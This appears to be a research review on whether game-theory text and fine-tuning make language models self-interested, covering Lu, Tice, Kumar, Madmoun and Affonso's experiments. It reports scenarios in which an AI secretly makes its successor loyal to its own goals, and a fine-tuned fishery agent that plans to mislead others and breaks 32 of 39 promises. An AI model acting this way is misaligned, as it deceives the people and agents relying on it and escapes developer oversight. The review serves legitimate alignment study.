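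In the same game, homo moralis cooperates as first mover, like homo economicus, but repays cooperation as second mover. Defecting instead would raise its own expected payoff, averaged over the two roles, from about 49.7 to 51.2. But if both players followed that strategy, one would get 34 and the other 90, an average of 62, whereas they would get 81 each by repaying cooperation. With equal weight on its own expected payoff and on the payoff if both players used its strategy, repaying is clearly better.

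The table shows results for the three games, including those for untrained GPT-4o prompted to act as a purely self-interested participant.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o told to be selfish | Homo economicus copy | Homo moralis copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates first | 30% | 97% | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: repays cooperation | 31% | 98% | 100% | 0% | 89% |
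| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 34% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 97% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 95% | 56% | 49% |

The homo economicus copy went from repaying cooperation 98% of the time to never repaying it. The homo moralis copy had the same amount of training on the same kind of game and still repaid cooperation 89% of the time. The difference must therefore come from the solutions in the training examples, not from extra training in general. Zhou and colleagues made no comparison of this kind.

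The selfish prompt had no such effect, and GPT-4o still repaid cooperation every time. But Horton and colleagues found that one sentence could make GPT-4o take the larger sum in dictator games. The difficulty of the task may explain the difference, since a dictator only has to compare two divisions of money, while Lu and colleagues' players had to consider eight payoffs and answer in at most 20 characters, which left no room to reason. The selfish prompt also made GPT-4o cooperate more often after a defection, which only loses it points, so it may have been trying to play selfishly but unable to work out how. Without any extra training, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same prisoner's dilemmas.

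### What the trained copies had learned

A selfish second mover always defects, so the second mover defects in all 400 of the homo economicus examples. A model could learn to do this without comparing any payoffs. The first mover's choice is a better test because the right answer varies. The copy failed this test. It cooperated as first mover in practically every run, although cooperating was the better choice in only one of the six test games under the forecast in its training examples.

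Cooperating first is never the better choice under the copy's own forecasts. In the hardest game, the copy predicted that 50% of second movers would repay cooperation and 47% would cooperate even after a defection. On those figures, cooperating first earns about 28 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that their choice of examples led the copy to cooperate first anyway. They had included many games in which homo economicus should cooperate first, to distinguish it from other types of player. The copy seems to have learned "cooperate first, then defect" as a fixed answer.

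The homo moralis copy did respond to payoffs. In the hardest game, repaying cooperation earns each player 45, but the two players average 50 if one exploits the other, so the Kantian term favours exploitation. This was the only game in which the copy usually refused to repay cooperation. It repaid it 32% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can evidently teach a model something more flexible than one fixed answer, at least if the right answers in the examples vary.

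The trustee's decision is the most direct test of whether the homo economicus copy had become self-interested. A self-interested trustee would always keep the money, but the copy returned some 55% of the time, down from 95% before training. It also returned money more often when doing so cost it more. It did so in about a third of runs when keeping everything paid 80 and left the investor with 20, and in about three quarters when keeping everything paid 90 and left the investor with 10. A player who dislikes leaving others with very little might behave this way.

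Lu and colleagues also tested versions without the "identity cues" that their fine-tuning had introduced. They judge that the cues had a limited effect, mainly because choices matched predictions about as well in both versions. But without the cues, the homo economicus copy returned money only 9% of the time. The experiment can therefore support either a strong or a weak claim about transfer to the trust game, depending on the version. The instructions for this game may also have confused the models. In the prompt printed in the paper, one sentence lets the trustee choose only if the investor picks "right", but the list of payoffs lets the trustee choose only if the investor picks "left".

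In the ultimatum game, training made the responder behave less like homo economicus. According to the game tree in an earlier version of the paper by Lu and colleagues, a responder who refuses an unequal offer gets the payoff S, which was always 10 points. The unequal offers were worth between 15 and 40 points, so homo economicus should accept them all. The trained copy accepted nearly every offer of 30 or more, about a quarter of the offers of 25, and none of the offers of 15. Untrained GPT-4o had accepted more than half of the offers of 15.

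The economic content of the training probably didn't cause this result, although it looks like what MacKenzie calls counterperformativity. The homo moralis copy also refused more offers than before, which suggests a side effect of fine-tuning on prisoner's dilemmas. The models answered in ones and zeros, and every homo economicus example had a zero for each of the second mover's choices. If a one meant accepting an offer, a habit of writing zero for the second mover would produce refusals. That habit can't be the whole explanation, because the homo economicus copy still accepted the better offers.

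A test about self-driving cars gave another odd result. Lu and colleagues asked the agents to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save 20 pedestrians, and how likely they would be to buy one that would protect its passengers at all costs. The homo economicus copy rated the self-sacrificing car at 87.5 when it imagined riding with a coworker and at 20 when it imagined riding with a relative. Lu and colleagues read this as self-interest that responds to personal stakes. But the copy's own life was at stake in both cases, so a purely self-interested buyer would have chosen the protective car, which the copy rated at almost zero both times.

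Even the clear result in the prisoner's dilemma may reflect instruction-following more than self-interest, because the test prompt told every model to maximise its points. Untrained GPT-4o had not done so, and the training may have taught it how to follow that instruction in this game. Testing the trained copy with a prompt that doesn't specify a goal would help settle this, but Lu and colleagues' comparisons don't include such a test.

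The training also changed the copy's forecasts. GPT-4o had predicted that 67% of second movers would reciprocate cooperation. After training, the copy predicted 50%, and the version without identity cues predicted 29%, close to the 28% in the training solutions. The solutions taught a calculation, an aim and a forecast together. Separating their effects would require training more copies, such as one on selfish choices with an optimistic forecast and another on the same choices with a pessimistic one.

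### Self-interested play without any economics

Models can also learn to play selfishly without studying economics problems. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had several open models play repeated social dilemmas against copies of themselves. They trained the models with a version of the reinforcement learning algorithm that Zhou and colleagues had used for Recon, but rewarded each player for its own points instead of for correct answers to problems.

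One of the games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had probably read about it, so the researchers removed its name and called the moves A and B. In another game, two players divided hats, books and balls that each player valued differently. Suppose the hats are worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the books the reverse. If both players claim everything, they split each item equally and get 5.5 each. If each claims only what it values more, they get 10 each. But a player who claims everything while the other claims only what it values more gets 10.5, so claiming everything is the dominant strategy in a single round.

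The models initially tended to cooperate, but average rewards in all the games fell to roughly what greedy players would get. This is close to a pure demonstration of the reward route, because the models learned through scoring that greedy play raised their own rewards, without any text describing it as rational.

Rewarding a model for its own points does not always make it greedy. The same researchers trained other agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for the fact that the other player is also learning. These agents still pursued their own long-run scores, but they cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones. This agrees with the folk theorem, which says that self-interest can lead to many different outcomes in repeated games. The greedy agents had settled on one that was poor for both players.

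### Solved problems and textbook prose

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on the prose of game theory or economics textbooks and then tested how it plays. Horton and colleagues, who raised the question of performativity, note that their paper is now online for models to learn from, but they did not train a model to test the idea. The closest experiments that use economics are those with Recon and GPT-4o, but textbooks might have a weaker or different effect for several reasons.

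In both experiments, the training examples cast the model as the one answering. Lu and colleagues addressed it as a strategic decision-maker, told it to maximise its payoff, and trained it on solutions written in the first person. A model trained on a textbook's description of the players Row and Column would still have to apply that description to itself.

Fine-tuning on solved problems also focuses training on the answers. When Zhou and colleagues trained Recon on worked solutions, they adjusted the model only for errors in predicting the solution, not the question. In pretraining, a model learns to predict every word of a textbook chapter, including the author's regret about mutual defection, the warning that payoffs need not be money, and the report that real people often cooperate. Four hundred solutions that all end with the second mover choosing selfishly leave out these comments.

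The order of training also differs. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on selfish choices after OpenAI had finished making it a helpful assistant, so no later training could weaken the effect. Textbooks are part of pretraining, so later training might weaken their effect. But pretraining could have a broader influence than 400 examples of one game, because its data includes game theory in many settings and forms.

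*Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) reports the kind of two-copy comparison still needed for textbooks, but on a different subject. The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on long, carefully reasoned writing about decisions in which the welfare of humans, AI systems and the natural world depends on one another. They trained a second copy on the same amount of similar writing without that theme. They then gave the original model and both copies 40 scenarios that invited them to sacrifice one party's interests, and counted how often each found the option that protected all three parties. The original model did so 55% of the time, the copy trained on interdependence 82.5% and the other copy 42.5%.

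The second copy did no better than the original, so the improvement probably came from the theme of the writing rather than the extra training. The comparison used one model, one training run per copy and only 40 scenarios, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. But it shows that prose can change a model's choices without giving it answers to imitate, and that a small research group could run a similar experiment with game theory textbooks. The closest experiments so far on how models predict others' behavior, including those by Kumar and colleagues, have used descriptions of how people behave instead of economic theory.

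## Experiments with documents and written lessons about how others behave

Textbook chapters are mostly description, so training on them is more like the experiments with descriptive text than like fine-tuning on solved problems. Two groups of researchers have trained models on descriptions of AI systems or of people, and a third group put written lessons about games in the prompt.

### Pretraining on stories about AI systems

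Tice and colleagues pretrained four models that differed only in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most documents about AI, roughly 9% of the total. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary web text plus invented documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

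The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any training as an assistant.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
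| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for each scenario in the first column, so the models may partly have memorised what AI systems do in those situations. They generated none for the scenarios in the second column. The good stories worked just as well in those scenarios, which suggests that the model had learned something general about how AI systems behave, but the bad stories made no difference.

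The model trained with most of the text about AI removed is the most relevant to textbooks. Nobody wrote that ordinary web text to make AI systems misbehave, yet the model that saw less of it chose the bad option less often. Researchers could filter out game theory in the same way, though each of these training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, chips used to train AI.

All four models then went through the same training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34% of the time in the first set of scenarios, and the model trained on good stories chose it 9% of the time. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25. The model trained on bad stories now behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.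 But some models that received the bad stories only near the end of pretraining stayed worse. Text about selfish players could therefore leave a finished assistant more selfish, less selfish or unchanged, depending partly on when in training the text appears.

Timing also affects how much text is needed. Half a billion tokens of good stories, added in the last 1% of training before the assistant stage, worked nearly as well as ten times as many spread throughout. After assistant training, the model given the stories late chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model. If developers save high-quality text such as textbooks for late in training, it would probably have more influence than its share of the data suggests.

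### Four accounts of what AI users want

Kumar and colleagues instead used synthetic-document fine-tuning to change what a model learned about other people. In this method, researchers write a short description of a world in which some claim is true, and a language model turns it into thousands of documents of different kinds. They then train a model on these documents and test it in situations that don't appear in them.

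Kumar and colleagues wrote four descriptions of why people use AI assistants. In the prosocial version, most users want to help others. In the self-advancing version, they pursue their own legitimate goals, and in the task-instrumental version they just want to finish the task. In the antisocial version, they seek an advantage over other people through deception, coercion or rule-breaking.

The documents came in matched sets of four, which shared a task, genre, outline and invented names but differed in motive. In one set, a product manager uses an assistant to draft a strategy document. Depending on the version, she wants to make the product usable for people with severe motor impairments (prosocial), advance her career (self-advancing), meet a project milestone (task-instrumental), or deceive her bosses into approving a bigger budget (antisocial). Any difference between the trained models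 should therefore come from the motives rather than the subject matter. A few hundred of the 13,008 sets were written as textbook chapters.

The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on about 11 million words of each version, and repeated each training run three times. The copies came to endorse the claims in their training text. Those trained on the antisocial version endorsed the claim about exploitative users 98% of the time, compared with 7% for the original model.

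### Trust games with people and a random device

The model played the investor in a trust game. It started with $10, and the experimenters tripled whatever it sent. In some versions, the model first saw a record of ten past exchanges in which the other player had returned either a lot (a good record) or very little (a bad one). In others, a random device with the same record decided how much to return, and another player still kept the rest. The table shows the average amount sent.

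| Who decides the return | Original model | Prosocial copies | Antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a good record | $6.21 | about $8.60 | $7.26 |
| AI user with a good record | $5.99 | about $8.60 | $3.66 |
| Device with a good record | $5.13 | $8.90 | $8.98 |
| Person with a bad record | $3.93 | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Device with a bad record | $3.64 | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The antisocial copies sent almost nothing to a person with a bad record but most of their money to a device with the same record, so general caution about losing money can't explain the difference. They were also much warier of AI users, the group in their training documents, than of other people with the same good record. The text seems to have changed what the models expected of others.

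The models' own forecasts fit that explanation less well. With no record to go on, the original model forecast a return of $11.30 if it sent a stranger the full $10, yet it sent $1.54 on average. After training, the antisocial copies forecast a lower return, $9.73, but sent more, $3.47. If returns are proportional to the amount sent, a self-interested investor should send everything based on the original model's forecast and nothing based on the antisocial copies' forecast. When AI users had good records, the prosocial and antisocial copies forecast almost the same return, about $15, but the antisocial copies sent less than half as much. Kumar and colleagues asked for forecasts and transfers in separate prompts, and a model's forecast in one prompt may have little influence on its choice in another.

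They also tested a dictator game in which the experimenters tripled the gift and the recipient could not return any of it. The original model gave a person nothing, as homo economicus would. The antisocial copies gave $3.02 on average, although the three copies differed widely. Because the original already gave nothing, reading about exploitative people could not have made the copies give less.

Gloomy text can apparently reduce how much a model invests without changing what it predicts about people. The researchers trained another copy of the model on accounts of bad luck in which nobody is to blame, such as a late frost that ruins an orchard. In one version of the trust game, this copy sent $2.50 while the original sent $3.50, although both predicted about the same return. Textbooks often dwell on how badly mutual defection turns out, so an experiment with textbooks would need a similar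 control.

### One antisocial agent in a shared fishery

Kumar and colleagues then had groups of five agents fish in the same lake for up to 12 months. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the agents then see one another's catches and discuss what to do next. The remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the stock returns to 100 tons. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own long-term income.

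| Group | Lasted 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 runs | 12.0 months |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 runs | 11.7 months |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 runs | 3.7 months |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 runs | 9.3 months |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 runs | 1.1 months |

A single antisocial agent ruined every group. It caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while each of the others caught 10. In all 15 runs, its private reasoning before that first catch included a plan to mislead the others. It later promised 39 times to stay within a limit and broke 32 of those promises. In one run it chose a catch of 12 tons because the excess over the agreed 10 would be easy to explain away, then told the others that it hadn't meant to upset the balance.

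The antisocial agent played badly for a self-interested agent. Judging from the total catch in these groups and how unequally the agents shared it, the antisocial agent ended with roughly 60 tons, compared with about 113 for an agent in an undisturbed group. Its private reasoning in one run hints at why. It planned to "secure a dominant position by imposing costs on the other fishermen". Homo economicus is indifferent to other people's losses and would never give up income to cause them.

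In its reasoning, the same agent also called the search for an unfair edge the "central regularity" of its environment, a phrase from the description on which its training documents were based. Those documents were about people who use AI assistants, but the model applied them to fishermen and then to itself. They were intended to change what the model expected of others, and evidently changed how it acted as well.

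The antisocial documents also showed AI assistants helping with bad projects, so the copies may have learned to be bad assistants. To test this, the researchers generated a new antisocial set meant to leave out how the assistants behaved. An agent trained on it still ruined all 15 groups. They also trained copies of Qwen on the bad-AI stories from Tice and colleagues. With one of these copies in each group, 5 of 15 groups lasted the full year, and the copy's private reasoning never included a plan to mislead. The test isn't perfect, because the new antisocial set still contained some descriptions of manipulative assistants, but the descriptions of people seem to account for most of the effect.

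Fine-tuning itself probably caused some of the damage, regardless of the documents' claims about people. The trained copies sometimes wrote an article instead of choosing how much to catch, and the researchers had to give every model, including the original, extra training to reduce this. Even groups of five prosocial copies kept the lake's fish from running out in only 6 of 15 runs, while groups of five original agents did so in every run.

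### A second model and smaller doses

To check their results, Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Its stated beliefs changed just as strongly. When given no record, prosocial copies sent a stranger $3.40, the original model $2.30 and antisocial copies $1.10, so this time antisocial training did reduce transfers below the original level. But the antisocial copies expected slightly more money back than the prosocial ones ($13.20 against $12.60), so the difference in trust in OLMo can't have come from the models' stated forecasts.

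One antisocial OLMo agent again ruined all 15 of its groups. With one prosocial agent, 7 of 15 groups lasted the year. Groups of five original OLMo agents lasted the year in only 3 of 5 runs, and groups of five prosocial copies never did. An antisocial agent therefore did harm with both models, but the prosocial agent's good record with Qwen depended on having four reliable partners.

The researchers also varied how much of Qwen's fine-tuning text was antisocial, filling the rest with ordinary web text. When 1% was antisocial, the copies endorsed the claim about exploitative users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. The antisocial text came from only about 130 different documents, each used roughly three times in training.

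One percent is a very small share, but the result concerns beliefs. The amount of money that copies sent to a stranger followed the share less closely ($4.38 at 1% and $3.51 at 100%). The 1% was also measured against a short final round of training. In the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, 1% was five billion tokens, about ten thousand times as much text. A few good textbooks could plausibly change a model's beliefs if it were trained on them last, but they might have no effect if they were scattered through trillions of tokens.

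### Descriptions of ordinary self-interest

The self-advancing documents are much closer to economics than the antisocial ones. The people in them want promotions, better skills and more influence, and pursue them without cheating anyone. In one invented forum thread, a parent objects that he mostly uses his assistant to help his children with their homework. Another user replies that the parent is really pursuing his own goal of being supportive. This kind of argument, familiar to readers of economics, can redefine any kindness as self-interest.

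Kumar and colleagues tested whether describing people as self-interested is enough to make a model suspicious. If so, the self-advancing copies should resemble the antisocial ones. The researchers asked the models to judge the intentions behind harmless, ambiguous and openly malicious requests, and to describe each user in their own words.

| Measure | Original model | Self-advancing copies | Antisocial copies |
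|---|---|---|---|
| Sees bad intent in harmless requests (Qwen) | 2% or less | 2% or less | 78% |
| Sees bad intent in ambiguous requests (Qwen) | 23% or less | 23% or less | 99% |
| Extra suspicion of ambiguous requests if the user's earlier requests were exploitative and not prosocial (Qwen) | 9 points | 26 points | 0 points |
| Describes users in terms of manipulation or deception (Qwen) | 5% | 8% or less | 36% |
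| Belief that the user wants an objective answer, from 0 to 1 (OLMo) | 0.68 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.17 |

The self-advancing copies hardly ever suspected ordinary users. When a user's earlier requests gave them a reason for suspicion, their suspicion rose more than the original model's. The prosocial and task-instrumental copies reacted about as strongly, so the descriptions of self-interest can't be the cause. The antisocial copies suspected nearly everyone from the start, so their suspicion had no room to rise with evidence. The self-advancing copies were clearly between the original and the antisocial copies only on the last measure, where the task-instrumental copies were in the same range.

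Self-advancing training spread the expectation of self-interest to groups that the documents had not described. The researchers asked the OLMo copies what AI companies mainly aim for and why they give their models safety training. The original OLMo favoured answers about benefiting and protecting the public, while the self-advancing copies favoured answers about companies advancing their commercial position and protecting themselves from liability. On these two questions and a third, about how people treat AI assistants, the self-advancing copies put between 72% and 92% of their probability on the self-interested answer. This result comes closest so far to showing that descriptive text can teach a general expectation of self-interest. But some of the answers repeated the wording behind the training documents almost exactly, including the phrase about respecting other people's rights, so the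 copies may partly have been recognising familiar language.

There is little sign that these copies became self-interested themselves. When OLMo copies chose between tasks that would benefit different parties, the self-advancing ones preferred helping a user or a third party to benefiting themselves. Qwen also remained about as unwilling to help with openly malicious requests after self-advancing training as before, while antisocial training made it considerably more willing.

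The most useful comparison would include a self-advancing agent, but the main trust-game results cover only the prosocial, antisocial and original models, and Kumar and colleagues never put a self-advancing agent in the fishery. Its behavior there would be hard to predict. Respect for other people's rights might keep it to the agreed catch, but an agent that catches 20 tons before the group has agreed on any limit breaks no rule, and neither does a trustee who keeps all the money. Even the self-advancing condition describes a gentler character than the homo economicus of the textbooks, who has no commitment to other people's rights.

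Training on self-advancing documents may also have had less effect because the models already expected people to be self-interested. Kumar and colleagues asked five leading commercial models to estimate why people use AI, and all of them gave the largest share to legitimate self-advancement. An early version of OLMo, taken after pretraining and some basic chat training, put task completion first, but the finished version put self-advancement first. Later training had raised its estimate of how self-interested people are, so textbooks in pretraining can't be the only source of that expectation.

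### Lessons from short games of defection

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, used text that looks much more like game theory, but put it in the prompt instead of training on it. Groups of four different models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek) played three short games in a row: a three-round, two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version, and a public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the results and wrote a lesson of a few sentences, which the researchers added to every player's prompt for later games.

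The final game was a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Each of the four players received 20 tokens a round, and contributions to the shared pool were multiplied by 1.6. Players could then spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent took three from the target.

Groups that played this game first, without any lessons, earned 211.7 tokens per player. Groups that completed the whole series earned 153.6, or 27.4% less. To test whether the lessons caused the drop, Madmoun and Lahlou repeated the series with neutral lessons such as "Consider your options carefully", and those groups earned 251.1.

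The original lessons used textbook vocabulary but got the theory wrong. One stated that "preemptive defection from round 1 is the dominant strategy" in the three-round game for four players. Constant defection is the equilibrium of that game, as it is in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but it is not a dominant strategy. Against three players who cooperate until somebody defects, a player who defects throughout earns 21 points, while one who cooperates twice and then defects earns 33.

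Madmoun and Lahlou call the effect of the lessons "learned pessimism". They sorted the players' written reasoning into types and found this pessimism in 62% of cases with the strategic lessons and in fewer than 5% with the neutral ones. A DeepSeek agent, for example, cited the earlier lessons to justify defecting from the first round onward.

The payoffs are harder to explain. Madmoun and Lahlou report a cooperation rate of 0% both for the groups with strategic lessons and for the groups with neutral ones, although their payoffs differed by almost 100 tokens. Each token in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens, a net gain to the group of 0.6. Each token spent on punishment destroys itself and three more. Over ten rounds, the average payoff per player must therefore be

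200 + 0.6 × tokens contributed − 4 × tokens spent on punishment

where both amounts are averages per player. If nobody contributes and nobody punishes, everyone ends with exactly 200. To reach 251.1, players in the neutral groups must have contributed at least 85 of their 200 tokens on average. The 0% can't mean that nobody contributed. It may count only players who contributed everything, or only the last round, when contributions often collapsed, but Madmoun and Lahlou don't define it.

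The groups with strategic lessons present the opposite puzzle, because they earned less than 200 tokens. Pessimists who expect everyone else to free-ride should contribute nothing and keep their 20 tokens each round, so they can't fall below 200 unless somebody punishes. For average earnings to drop to 153.6, players must have spent an average of at least 11.6 tokens on punishment and lost about 35 more to punishment by others. Self-interested players who reason backwards from the last round would never punish, since punishing costs them tokens and can't deter anyone once the game is ending.

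Learned pessimism can therefore explain the low contributions, but it at most partly explains the low payoffs. Some agents used the lessons to justify punishing. One DeepSeek agent, which had played only one preparatory game, cited them when it punished a player for contributing 10 tokens while the others contributed 12 to 15. The lessons may have led agents to contribute less, as homo economicus would, but also to punish more, which it would not do, leaving them worse off than four perfectly selfish players.

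The size of the effect is also uncertain. The models' weights never changed, and the prompt for the final game listed only that game's history, so the earlier games could influence players only through the lessons. Players with neutral lessons should therefore have behaved much like players with none, but they earned 39 tokens more. In a separate experiment on communication between agents, groups that played the same game without lessons or messages averaged only 184.4 tokens. All three averages are above the 153.6 tokens earned with strategic lessons, which supports the claim that those lessons reduced earnings. But the loss would be about 17% instead of 27% if it were measured against the lowest of the three.

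### From these texts to a textbook

None of these texts is a game theory textbook, and the differences could strengthen or weaken the effect. Kumar and colleagues instructed the model that generated their documents to state the claim about users early, repeat it and avoid hedging. Textbooks hedge more, but their caveats may not stop a model from taking the assumption of selfishness literally. Kumar and colleagues cite research by Mayne and others in which models adopted claims that the training documents had marked as false.

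The most dramatic results also came from descriptions of malice. Textbook players don't lie for the sake of lying or enjoy other people's losses, and the descriptions of legitimate self-interest produced much less suspicion. If textbooks work similarly, they should make models expect self-interest from more kinds of people and organisations without making the models hostile. It is not known whether such a model would also invest less or catch more fish.

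Of these experiments, Madmoun and Lahlou's used the lessons closest in content to a textbook, but its method was the least like training on one. Like the lesson at Santa Clara, these lessons were advice that the players may simply have followed. The experiment is more directly relevant to companies whose agents keep notes from one task and consult them in the next. Such an agent could write a bad summary of game theory after one disappointing negotiation and act on it in all later ones.

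Researchers could test textbooks directly by adding game theory chapters to Kumar and colleagues' design, with chapters on unrelated mathematics as a control. Each original fine-tuning run took a little over a day on a single graphics processor.

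## How released models play standard games

Developers keep most of their training data secret, but standard game theory is all over the web, so the large released models were probably pretrained on much the same material about it. In the largest survey so far, models released between 2024 and early 2026 scored similarly on tests of strategic reasoning, but some almost never cooperated and others cooperated most of the time. This suggests that exposure to game theory in pretraining is not enough to make a model self-interested.

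### Twenty-five models and 38 games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers make 826,990 decisions across 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds. Each prompt contained the rules and payoffs in words, the total number of rounds and the history of play, followed by a choice between options with neutral labels such as J and F. The paper's sample prompt contains no goal, which makes the choices better evidence about self-interest than those in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, who told models to maximise their points.

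Affonso used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, to measure how much the models differed. It was 0.06 for coordination, meaning how often a model's choice matched its partner's in games such as the stag hunt. It was 0.11 for strategic depth, which covers beauty contests and games that call for backward induction.

For cooperation, Affonso instead emphasises the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, which was 48. This ratio overstates the variation because the lowest rate was close to zero. The coefficient of variation, calculated from the 25 published rates, is about 0.5, so cooperation varied roughly five to eight times as much as the two measures of skill.

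The table gives the cooperation rates of 15 of the models.

| Model | Released | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 69.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 2024 | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 53.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2025 | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2025 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2025 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.3 | 2026 | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 48.4% |
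| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 56.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 35.7% |

For comparison, Affonso cites an average of about 37% for people in single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative from one generation to the next, while Google's Flash models became much more cooperative. The larger models followed neither trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated about as often as GPT-4o Mini had two years earlier, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. On the published rates, a company that moved from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see the share of uncooperative choices rise from about 50% to 94%, a big change if it expected the new model to behave like the old one. Affonso mistakenly warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often, but 33 is the ratio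 between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

These rates pool ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and one each about sharing a resource, splitting a restaurant bill, and deciding whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. In the bar game, a selfish player who expects a crowd should stay at home, so an "uncooperative" choice there is not always the selfish one.

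The evidence that skill converges is also weaker than the coefficients suggest. In a game with two options, a player who tosses a coin matches its partner half the time, so coordination scores have little room to spread out. The models scored between 62% and 85%. One of the games counted as coordination was matching pennies, in which one player tries not to match. A low coefficient shows only that the models are similarly skilled, and they could all be mediocre.

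### Different opponents for different models

Affonso ran two experiments and pooled the results. In the first, sixteen mostly small models played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, five times for each pairing. In the second, nine larger models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and all the Claude models except Haiku, played only against fixed strategies, once for each pairing. Thirteen fixed strategies were available for the prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

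Most of the models respond to what the other player does, so their cooperation rates depend partly on their opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 68.5% and 5.1%. But Haiku's opponents had defected in the previous round half of the time, compared with 28% for Opus. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%, and the gap between the two models would have been 17 points instead of 32. Some of the defections that Haiku met were probably retaliation for its own, so the true difference lies between 17 and 32 points. Affonso takes the gap as a sign that Anthropic's more capable models are more cooperative. They may be, but up to half of the gap could be due to differences in how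 their opponents played.

Differences between opponents can't explain why GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated. They also can't explain why Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), a pattern that fits no sensible strategy, selfish or kind.

Averages can also make models seem more like people than they are. In Affonso's survey, 12 of the 25 models had cooperation rates between 20% and 50%. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) uses the same range for humans in the prisoner's dilemma, but none of its twelve models fell within it. They were all either far more cooperative or entirely uncooperative. In that study's public goods game, most models first contributed about as much as people do. People usually give less as the game goes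 on, but only one of the eleven models with complete results did, and seven gave more by the end.

Older and smaller models mostly cooperate more than people do. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both from 2024. When players changed partners between games, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

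### The last round of ten

The last round is the best test of self-interest in Affonso's data. Backward induction predicts defection in every round, but cooperating early can benefit a player if the other player might return it. In round ten, a player has nothing left to gain from a good reputation. According to Affonso, people cooperate in the final round of such games about 10% to 20% of the time.

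| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's overall cooperation rate was 56%, but its play in the last round looks purely self-interested. It played as a selfish agent should if it doesn't expect the other player to reason backward from the last round to the first. Its written reasoning also fits this explanation, since it often mentioned trust and reputation up to round nine and defection in round ten.

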